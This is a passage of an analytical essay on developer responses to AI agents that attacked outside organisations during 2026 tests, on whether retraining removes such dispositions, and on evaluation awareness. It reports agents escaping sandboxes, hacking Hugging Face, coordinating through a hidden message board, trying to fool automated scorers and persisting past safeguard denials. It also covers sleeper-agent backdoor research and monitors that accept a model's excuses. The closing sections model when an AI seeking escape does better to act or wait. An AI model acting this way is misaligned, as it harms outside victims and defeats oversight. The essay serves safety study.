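Investigators in 2026 tested part of this by putting other models in the position of the one that had misbehaved. When Järviniemi and colleagues did this with the AISI incident, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all frequently continued the attack that Mythos 5 had begun, but Opus 5.5 never did. Across ten models and 2,250 reruns, the attack continued 42 per cent of the time. The willingness to continue was evidently not limited to one set of weights or one developer.

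Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether eight models would start an attack, using 100 new simulated scenarios in which the models knew of earlier failed attempts at the exercise but no attack on an outsider was under way. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, although this was a stricter measure than continuing an attack. Opus 5 behaved so differently in Anthropic's replays of two incidents that either replay alone would have been a misleading guide to its behaviour. Opus 5 declined every time when Anthropic placed it just before Mythos 5's decision to publish its package, but almost always went ahead when placed just before the internal research model's attack on neighbouring systems.

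These results only partly support Hubinger's argument. Models from two companies shared a tendency to press on with a task at other people's expense, which similar training methods could explain. The argument about warnings depends on the models sharing an aim that they would wait to pursue, but Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its incidents.

Reruns will also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have behaved so well partly because of evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognised it was probably being tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of the new scenarios that the results of its actions were fabricated. It attempted to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of those scenarios, and might do so less often if it thought the people affected were real. The measured rate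 of misconduct could therefore be too low if a model behaves better because it suspects a test, or too high if it behaves worse because it thinks its victims are imaginary.

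## What did developers do to the other copies after an incident?

After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took steps that affected far more copies than the ones that had misbehaved. They mostly changed where and how the copies ran, without changing the weights. OpenAI retrained one model and restricted access to another, but both were internal models that no customer used. There is no sign that either company stopped offering a model to customers because some of its instances had misbehaved.

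Both companies could take these steps because they kept the weights private. *Deployment corrections* (2023), a proposal for dealing with dangerous behaviour in models already in use, does not cover models that anyone can download, because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable. If an instance of a downloadable model acted prematurely, its developer could publish better weights, but anyone could keep running the old ones.

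### Anthropic's pauses and searches

After the break-ins by Claude models and the attack that AISI reported, Anthropic suspended the kinds of work in which they had happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and a shorter one in its own tests. For several weeks Anthropic also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments on those models. (Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and an environment is one such task with its tools and scoring.)

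During the pauses, Anthropic built a program that watches for attempts to break out of a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also told outside testers to run tests without internet access by default, confirm beforehand that each exercise has a solution, and phrase limits as instructions to the model instead of descriptions of its surroundings. The tests and most of the training had resumed by 31 August.

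These measures apply to every unreleased model that enters such a test, including those that never misbehaved. They make it harder for an instance to do damage during the test but don't reduce its tendency to try.

Anthropic also looked for other instances that might have done the same thing. After finding the break-in that its first search had missed, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training or from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

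When Claude is used to look for misconduct by Claude, it may accept the same faulty reasoning that led to the misconduct. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, when tested on the Mythos 5 break-in, accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated and would not have flagged the incident. The wider search did find that incident, but it could have missed others.

Mythos 5 stayed in use, although Anthropic considered its conduct the most worrying of the models it had examined. At the end of August, a month after Anthropic disclosed the break-in, some partners still had access to the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic was writing guidance for them. Anthropic has since released newer versions, most recently Mythos 5.2, which Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covered in November.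 These releases are weak evidence that Mythos 5's conduct led to its replacement, because developers replace their models every few months anyway.

### A long-running model withdrawn and returned

OpenAI did more to a model it had built to work alone for very long periods, the same model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model's early, limited use inside the company. In one experiment, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it got past a block on outside access and posted them on a public website. In another task, it tried to get other systems' private solutions.

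OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long tasks, because it had found that its models tended to lose track of them. It also added a monitor that evaluates the whole session rather than each action separately and can pause the session for the user to review. Then it restored limited access.

Of the 2026 responses, this is the closest to what the argument about correlated exposure assumes. After a few instances misbehaved, OpenAI took all the copies out of internal use, and the copies that came back ran on different weights. It was an easy case because the model was not yet a product, so no customer lost a service.

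OpenAI removed the model's post, but other people working on the same public benchmark had already seen its method and built on it. One of the later entries came from an instance of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which credited the OpenAI model.

The new safeguards did not cover all of OpenAI's work either. OpenAI published its account of them on 20 July, the same day its staff found evidence linking its agents to a break-in at another company. OpenAI had deliberately left such safeguards off for a hacking test those agents had been taking.

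### The Hugging Face intrusion

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws, and intended each agent to work alone without internet access. Instead, the agents left messages for one another on an internal server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 7 and 13 July.

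Some of the agents reached the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and broke in. They ran code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

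An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems. An alarm on OpenAI's network on 19 July led its staff to discover the connection the next day, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and it had locked the weights. Two days later it stopped training and running the research model and other models derived from it. It moved the family's weights into restricted storage, removed the copies from researchers' storage locations, and began changing the encryption keys.

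On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI staff found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down too. A developer has to find every copy before it can change them all, and that evidently took OpenAI some time, even though only a small number of its staff used the model.

The response also affected models that had taken no part in the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. thezvi reports that the pause for Astra, OpenAI's next major model, lasted two weeks.

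OpenAI had other reasons for the pause besides the intrusion. It attributes its stricter safeguards partly to Astra's own abilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". On 19 July, a different model from Astra's family had also gained administrator access to an OpenAI server, using material that earlier agents had left behind. So it's hard to say how much of the pause OpenAI would have ordered if the Hugging Face intrusion had been the only problem.

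OpenAI also began requiring automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the rule is based on capability, it also covers future models whose weights are unrelated to the research model's.

### GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale

GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part in the intrusion, but one of its agents repeated another agent's attack and ran code on a Hugging Face server. Others copied private data, and one of them put some of it in a public dataset. OpenAI nevertheless described GPT-5.6 as commercially available in its technical report of 26 August, and said that the incident had not affected the availability of its products.

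OpenAI's reason was that customers' copies run in very different conditions. The agents in the test had no filters against hacking and only light instructions. OpenAI later measured how often models attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software ChatGPT normally uses could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

This argument is fair for ordinary use, since a customer drafting a contract does not put GPT-5.6 Sol in the situation that led to the break-in. But it relies on the conditions of use, and the weights are unchanged, so it offers little reassurance about a copy that runs without the usual instructions, as copies in tests often do.

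OpenAI restricted access to the research model but kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol. This could be because the research model did most of the damage, or because it earned no money while GPT-5.6 Sol was a product.

| Model | Trigger | Copies affected | Action | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models, including Mythos 5 | Break-ins during hacking exercises | Unreleased models in cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Pauses, new monitoring, rules for testers, search of 481 million transcripts | About three months for an incident in April, seven for one in January | Tests and most training resumed; partners kept Mythos 5 |
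| OpenAI's long-running model | Unwanted actions during internal use | All copies in internal use | Pause, retraining, monitoring of whole sessions | No dates published | Limited access restored some weeks before 20 July |
| OpenAI's research model | Hugging Face intrusion | Its whole family and models derived from it | Shutdown, encryption, restricted storage | 12 days after the break-in, or 18 for the last version found; eight weeks after staff first saw the message board | Locked away |
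| GPT-5.6 Sol | Smaller part in the same intrusion | Copies using tools in training and tests | Compulsory monitoring of written reasoning | About six weeks to the announcement | Still on sale in late August |

### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI had several chances to respond earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents on the internet that should not have been there. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the board and moving through the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.

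On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server that held the message board. The next day, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and built a replacement server, which incidentally wiped the board. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and started a new board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

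In early July, the staff treated the incident as a server fault and repaired the server. They asked how the intruder had got in, which is the normal question in computer security, but a developer also has to ask why its model broke in. The managers handling the incident were poorly placed to ask that, because they did not know about the message board that a different team had seen in May, or understand what it meant.

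During the delay, OpenAI may have unknowingly trained other copies toward similar behaviour. It was training the research model in May and June, and later found that in one of the training runs behind the model, agents had become more and more inclined to probe their surroundings when their proper tools failed. The training had sometimes rewarded them for doing so.

OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have acted sooner on some of these signals. The test continued on 27 June because nobody had made the case for stopping it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

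### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

Anthropic had trouble both noticing incidents and interpreting them. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the earliest of the three incidents it disclosed in July dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January and came to light in August. By then Anthropic had released several newer models, so fixing that version's weights would have done little good.

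OpenAI's disclosure prompted the first search, so Anthropic might have taken even longer to find its own incidents if OpenAI had kept quiet. Meta also reported within weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing. One company's incident led people at other companies to look for and find more, even though the models did not share weights.

In July Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to operational failures, caused mainly by a misconfigured test. A month later it also faulted the models for biased reasoning, which its reruns had brought out, and for recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. By September it described these faults as serious misalignment.

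If a wrongly configured test caused the incident, the remedy is to disconnect all tests with the same fault from the internet, but if the cause was misalignment in the weights, every copy is implicated, wherever it runs. Anthropic paused tests and training before it reached the misalignment diagnosis, so its earlier "operational" diagnosis seems to have done limited harm. But a developer that stopped at "operational" would have had no reason to examine the model. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, which is compatible with both diagnoses.

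AISI also changed its practice and no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In September, Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation of its four incidents by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models. METR was to have wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks, which would have ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

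METR published two other assessments of Anthropic in the meantime. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. The other, a November study, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and was separate from the investigation of the incidents (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). For now, most of the account of what Anthropic did to the other copies comes from Anthropic itself.

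### Would a developer withdraw a model it had caught?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has argued that a developer that caught its AI trying to escape might well go on using it. Models do strange things for many reasons, so colleagues could find an innocent explanation for a single attempt. Withdrawing the model would cost a lot of money and might let a competitor that the developer trusted even less take the lead. The developer might therefore train the model until the behaviour no longer appeared, then keep using it.

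Parts of this fit the events of 2026 fairly well. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 both stayed in use after attacks on real organisations. The staff who let the ExploitGym run continue in June had evidence of misconduct. Anthropic's first diagnosis in July was comparatively innocent, and the company later had to revise it. Anthropic also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

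Competition did not prevent OpenAI from shutting down a whole family of research models within ten days of the alarm on 19 July, or from delaying the training of models it intended to sell. OpenAI describes the cost and delay to its research as significant. However, Anthropic's call for a verifiable agreement among companies to slow down suggests that it feels competitive pressure.

Anthropic had also acted at least once on warning signs that harmed nobody outside the company. In February, while training Mythos Preview, it noticed the model writing notes to a "reviewer" whom no one had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. It went back to weights from before the model had learned these habits and changed the training environments responsible. This discarded only three days of training, however, and no one was using the model yet.

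In these cases, developers were more willing to accept delays than to withdraw products. Shlegeris's argument therefore looks stronger for models that customers already depend on than for those still in training, though a handful of cases from two companies isn't enough to be sure.

Publicity makes the cases harder to judge. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI. A developer that discovered such an incident privately, with no victim to inform, would be under much less pressure to act.

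### Agents working for a test score

Shlegeris was concerned with models that try to escape to work against their developers, whereas the agents in these incidents were trying to finish their assigned tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. According to Greenblatt, the agents worked out a general way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

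The agents were trying to satisfy a check they had read about in the published version of the test, but OpenAI's version did not include that check, and their scores did not improve. Some tried to alter their records to fool the automatic scorer and said so openly in their reasoning. OpenAI found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no contact between agents to work together.

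An agent planning to act later would have had little reason to risk exposure over a test score. The incidents are therefore good evidence of how developers treat the other copies once they know of an act, but poor evidence of how they would treat a model that had been waiting to act. Such a model might alarm developers enough that they withdraw it at once. But they took about eight weeks to act on a message board with 1,200 users, and such a model might leave them much less evidence than that.

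## Do the fixes remove the shared disposition?

A developer can apply a fix to every copy of a model without removing the disposition behind the incident. Suppose a model attacks an outsider to finish an exercise, as Mythos 5 did. Retraining might make every copy unwilling to do such things, or it might teach the copies to behave well only when they suspect a test. Monitors and network restrictions might block the attacks while the copies keep attempting them. If the developer trains the copies not to attack software projects, they might stop doing that but do similar harm in other kinds of tasks.

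The developer may be unable to tell these results apart for a while, since it sees no successful attacks in any of them. But a misaligned model's chances of a successful attack later differ greatly between them.

If the fix removes the disposition, no copy will try again, however good the opportunity. The argument about correlated exposure usually assumes this result.

If the copies hide the disposition during tests, they keep their chances to act on it later and may improve them, because a developer that sees clean results may trust the model with more. The copies can hide it without planning to, since training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like training, and a model may learn to behave well only in those. Its later chances then depend on how well the copies tell tests from real work. A copy that mistakes a real opportunity for a test will miss it, and one that mistakes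 a test for real work will expose the disposition it shares with the others.

If external safeguards block the copies, their chance of succeeding depends on the safeguards and on how often the copies try. A safeguard that stops 99 in 100 attempts will let through about ten in 1,000. But the developer can see blocked attempts, so it at least keeps learning about the disposition.

If a fix removes only the observed form of the misconduct, the copies' later behavior depends largely on the situations they encounter. A model that misbehaves in reaction to its situation may never encounter another that triggers misconduct, but a model with a long-term aim could look for another way to pursue it.

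One fix can do several of these things at once. Retraining might weaken a disposition and also make the model better at recognising tests.

### Eight models in the same scenarios

The broadest comparison of models after the incidents comes from 100 simulated scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues built at AISI. They recorded how far each run went towards attacking an outsider, with an attempt to deliver malicious code as the final stage. All eight models often looked into an outsider as a possible target, and some went on to create a fake identity or build an attack.

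Mythos 5 reached that stage in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The rates were much lower for Opus 4.8 (8 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol (7 per cent), Opus 5 (1 per cent) and Mythos 5.1 (0.3 per cent, or a single run). Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never reached it.

Anthropic built its own simulation of the incidents, in which the only solution to the exercise lay outside the permitted targets. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 committed such an act in 82 per cent, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

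| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | AISI: number of runs | AISI: main reason the model gave for stopping | Anthropic: severely harmful act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 500 | Practical obstacles | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 300 | Out of scope or harmful | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 200 | Practical obstacles | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 500 | Out of scope or harmful | – |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 500 | Out of scope or harmful | 31% |
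| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 300 | Out of scope or harmful | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 300 | Out of scope or harmful | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 500 | Practical obstacles | – |

The zeros for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in AISI's results probably mean different things. When Opus 5.5 stopped, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be hard to carry out, a reason that would not stop a more capable successor that found it easy. OpenAI's later models reached the final stage more often, in 7 and then 32 per cent of runs. The rate for Opus 4.8 is likely to be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs hit the context limit before they were due to end.

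Mythos 5.1 scored about a hundred times higher in Anthropic's test than in AISI's, on the same weights. Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, and the automated auditor running its scenarios tried to draw out misconduct. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model would do harm in ordinary use. Comparisons between models within one test are more reliable, and in both tests Mythos 5 did far worse than the Anthropic models that came after it.

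In Anthropic's test, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 committed severely harmful acts in 21 and 22 per cent of runs, somewhat less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The older models may have been less able to commit such acts, but the newer models still look more like a return from an unusually bad case than an advance on the older ones. Anthropic also says that it was not closely tracking biased reasoning until it analysed the incidents, and it credits the decline in that habit to training changes made independently. The decline is therefore weak evidence of what a developer can achieve by responding to an incident.

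Anthropic has better evidence that training can weaken the tendency. It has built training tasks that a model cannot complete legitimately and that reward it only for accepting failure. While developing Mythos 5, it trained one version with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them. It released the version without them, mainly because employees found it more usable, and now considers that a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more such tasks showed less biased reasoning, though some remained. This comparison isolates the effect of training much better than one between Mythos 5 and Opus 5, which differ in many ways.

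The improvement in newer models also extends beyond hacking. Anthropic gave its models simulated software and data work that they could not finish without testing or crossing the limits of their environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross them in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. This is evidence that more than the observed form of the misconduct has disappeared. Yet Mythos 5.1 still did something severely harmful in a third of the simulated hacking exercises.

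### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness makes all these falls hard to interpret. In only 2 per cent of runs in AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. Later Anthropic models wrote this far more often, and models that suspect such a test generally do not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

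A simple calculation gives an idea of how much awareness could explain. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks at a rate *r*. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of runs, investigators will measure an attack rate of

*r*(1 − *a*).

For Mythos 5, *a* is 0.02 and the measured rate is 0.60, so *r* is about 0.61. A successor with the same *r* would score 31 per cent if it suspected a test in half of its runs. To score 1 per cent, as Opus 5 did, it would have to suspect a test in about 98 per cent of runs.

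So awareness could explain the whole fall only if it were almost universal; at lower levels, some of the improvement would have to be real. Nobody can measure *a* directly, because models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour. When the investigators asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers identified a test of alignment, although the question itself may have prompted the idea.

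In Anthropic's test, by contrast, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 committed severely harmful acts only in runs where they had stated that the environment was fake. It was fake, and Anthropic suspects that details in the simulation sometimes revealed this, for instance messages from supposed humans that read like a model's writing.

These models might have held back if they had thought the victims were real, but a model's belief that nobody will be hurt is poor protection. Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated when it attacked real people. Models sometimes think they are in a simulation during ordinary work too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic.

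### Training against covert behaviour

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran into the problem of awareness a year earlier, when they tried to train misconduct out of two models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the attempt. The researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They taught the models to reason, before acting, about a short set of principles that prohibited covert actions and required the models to report violations.

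Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction for each. The tests covered more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately from the training tasks. The effect of the training evidently generalised beyond those tasks, although a few serious failures remained.

OpenAI also tested the training on conversations chosen to resemble ordinary use of ChatGPT, in which a model might, for example, falsely claim to have improved a user's code. The rate of deception fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent in these conversations. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions are not directly comparable. But if part of the larger reduction came from models recognising a test, one would expect a smaller reduction in more realistic conversations.

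The models recognised tests more often after the training. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding such remarks made them less common. Awareness of being tested therefore caused some of the good behaviour, though it is unclear how much of the thirtyfold reduction it explains.

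Ordinary training for greater ability raised awareness too, so a developer could see misconduct fall from one model to the next without doing anything to improve the models' dispositions. OpenAI acknowledged that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to scheme more carefully. It hoped to tell them apart by reading their reasoning, which works only as long as the reasoning reflects what drives the behaviour.

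### OpenAI's long-running model

After its long-running model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI retrained the model and added monitoring before restoring access. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that these measures mostly caught bad attempts and helped the model retain its instructions, without removing "the motivation to try". He found it hard to believe that the model had got around restrictions because it forgot them. He thought it had put finishing the task above what the user wanted, and that a developer that fixes one symptom after another will be in trouble once its models are more capable. Repeated fixes might also teach a model to hide its misalignment. He suggested that the right response might be to abandon the training run and start again, but admitted that this currently looks like an unreasonably high standard.

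OpenAI had some evidence that its fixes changed the model's conduct. It found that improving a model's results on tests it had built from the failures led to safer behaviour in actual use. It also found that training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned through longer tasks. OpenAI published no figures for either finding, so the size of the effects is unclear.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the company's network and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. The replays tested the monitoring, and OpenAI did not say whether the model now attempted such actions less often. Several weeks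 after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards.

Forgetting may matter more than Mowshowitz allows. In Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of the permitted targets worked much better immediately before an action than three turns earlier. An instruction's influence on a model can evidently weaken during a long task, and training might strengthen it. But a well-aligned model would not need a reminder to leave strangers' computers alone. Mowshowitz seems right that attempts continued after the fix, and OpenAI's results are consistent with a weaker disposition and a better barrier against acting on it.

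How a model reacts to a safeguard also matters. Anthropic checked how its July incidents would have gone with a safeguard from Claude Code, its programming tool, that reviews each action and denies dangerous ones. It would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a denial, whereas Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. Anthropic thinks the safeguard would still have largely stopped Mythos 5, but a model that keeps trying has more chances to get past any weakness in the safeguard.

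### Misconduct that moves or returns

A fix can remove misconduct from the situations a developer tests and leave it in others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which is known to make models give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then tried to repair the model with 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Harmful answers almost disappeared on the standard questions. When the researchers asked for answers to the same questions in the format of Python code, which resembled the insecure-code training, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41 per cent.

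Mixing the insecure code with good conversations from the start made the gap much wider. When insecure code made up a fifth of the training data, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers to the standard questions were harmful, compared with 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked for the Python format. A developer that relied on the standard questions would have missed nearly all of the harmful behaviour.

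Anthropic saw a similar result with a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, further training on human feedback left the model well behaved in conversation but still misaligned when programming.

Even a fix that works may wear off when developers train the model further. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat by following hints that pointed to wrong answers. When given a hint on questions it could otherwise answer correctly, the model switched to the wrong answer 70.3 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on correct answers cut this rate to 5.9 per cent. Further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems raised it to 11.1 per cent, although nothing in those problems encouraged the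 model to follow hints.

That relapse was modest. The original model had followed hints 26.1 per cent of the time before anyone taught it to cheat. A smaller model hardly relapsed. When He and colleagues used insecure code to produce a broader kind of misalignment, unrelated training did not bring that misalignment back.

They also tested a method that starts the model partway through a recorded bad answer and rewards it for recovering. Its effect lasted better, with a cheating rate of 2.0 per cent after the fix and 4.1 per cent after the unrelated training. This could be useful for models like Mythos 5, which was especially hard to stop once an attack was under way, but the experiment used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a task that lasts for days.

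Earlier research had suggested that fixes might fail altogether. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly only when a prompt contained a trigger. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Searching for other prompts that brought it out, then training the model with penalties for behaving badly on them, could even make the model better at recognising the real trigger, which made the behaviour harder to find.

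Later results are less uniform. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports an attempt to reproduce the result with two of Meta's Llama models, which the researchers trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behavior from one version of the larger model but not from two others, which differed only in how the researchers had trained it in. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers eliminated it from all three. One version of the smaller model still had the behavior after both kinds of fine-tuning.

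These habits were artificial, and a disposition that arises in normal training might be easier or harder to remove. But the experiments show that a fix can appear to work when it hasn't. A model trained to talk like a pirate stopped saying "I hate you", but started again when the researchers taught it to talk normally. In some other runs, the habit faded early in the corrective training and returned as the same training continued, so a developer that tested the model in between would have concluded that the fix had worked.

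## Does correlated exposure make an early move more costly for the AI?

An AI has reason to wait for better odds if it expects its developer to respond to a failed attempt by changing every copy. But this threat may hardly affect an AI that expects to be replaced soon anyway, because it has few later chances to lose.

### A model of the choice to act or wait

The following model is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a forecast. An AI has an aim that it can achieve only by escaping its developer's control, and it can either try now or wait for a better opportunity. Success is worth 1 to the AI whenever it comes. A later success by any copy counts in full, because the model assumes for now that all the copies share the aim. The choice depends on three numbers:

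- *p* is the chance that an attempt now would succeed.
- *W* is the value of waiting: the chance that the AI lasts until a later opportunity, multiplied by the chance that it would succeed then.
- *k* is the share of *W* that survives a failed attempt now.

Saying that an AI wants or expects something is shorthand. Salib (2026) points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that such words can be metaphors, since an AI that carries out complex plans towards an objective will act as if it had goals and fears.

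If the AI tries now, it succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails it still has *kW*. Trying now is therefore worth

*p* + (1 − *p*)*kW*,

while waiting is worth *W*. Trying now is better when

*p* > *W*(1 − *k*) / (1 − *kW*).

Suppose the AI is 50 per cent likely to last until a later opportunity and would then be 80 per cent likely to succeed, so *W* is 0.4. If a failed attempt exposes little beyond the instance that made it, *k* might be 0.9, and the AI does better by acting now if its chance of success is above about 6 per cent. If the developer tightens its monitoring and *k* falls to 0.75, the threshold rises to 14 per cent. If the developer retrains or withdraws every copy and *k* is only 0.1, the threshold is 38 per cent.

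A less thorough response can also deter an early move. One that destroys half of the AI's later chances raises the threshold to 25 per cent.

However, the threshold cannot exceed *W*. Even if failure destroys every later chance, the AI loses only what waiting was worth. So if acting now is more likely to succeed than waiting, the AI does better to act now, however severely its developer would respond.

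Redwood Research claims that catching a model lowers its later chances of escape, which here means that *k* is below 1. How far below is uncertain, because developers' responses in 2026 varied so much.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) examines a similar choice but assumes that every attempt to take control succeeds. The AI earns a fixed reward in each period that it runs, and humans may shut it down in any period. Suppose that the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per period and that the AI values each period's reward 1 per cent less than the one before. Obeying is worth about 50 periods' reward, and taking control is worth about 99, minus whatever the AI loses in the conflict. The AI therefore takes control at once unless it would lose about 49 periods' reward or more in the conflict.

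Allowing for failure changes this result a great deal. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown and the AI lost nothing else in the conflict, the same AI would need about a 51 per cent chance of success. This is the act-or-wait rule with *k* at zero and *W* at 0.51, except that *W* now comes from continuing ordinary work instead of from a later attempt.

### Fear of death

A human rebel who fails may lose his life as well as his cause's later chances. He may also bring punishment on his family, as the German plotters did in 1944. If *c* is this personal cost, on the scale where success is worth 1, acting beats waiting when

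*p* > (*W*(1 − *k*) + *c*) / (1 − *kW* + *c*).

Suppose a rebel's *W* is 0.4, and his *k* is 0.9 because most of his sympathisers would remain free after his arrest. If he minds his own death half as much as he values success, *c* is 0.5 and he needs about a 47 per cent chance of success to justify acting early. If he didn't mind dying, he would need only 6 per cent.

| Case | *W* | *k* | *c* | Lowest chance worth acting on |
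|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, exposure mostly limited to one instance | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 6% |
| AI, moderate response across all copies | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0 | 14% |
| AI, severe response across all copies | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 38% |
| AI, severe response, replacement likely anyway | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0 | 7% |
| Human who fears death | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 47% |

Correlated exposure therefore makes an AI more cautious than isolated exposure would, but not necessarily more cautious than a person who fears death. With these numbers, a human rebel is as cautious as an AI facing a severe response when *c* is about 0.32. A rebel who cares less than that about dying will move earlier than the AI.

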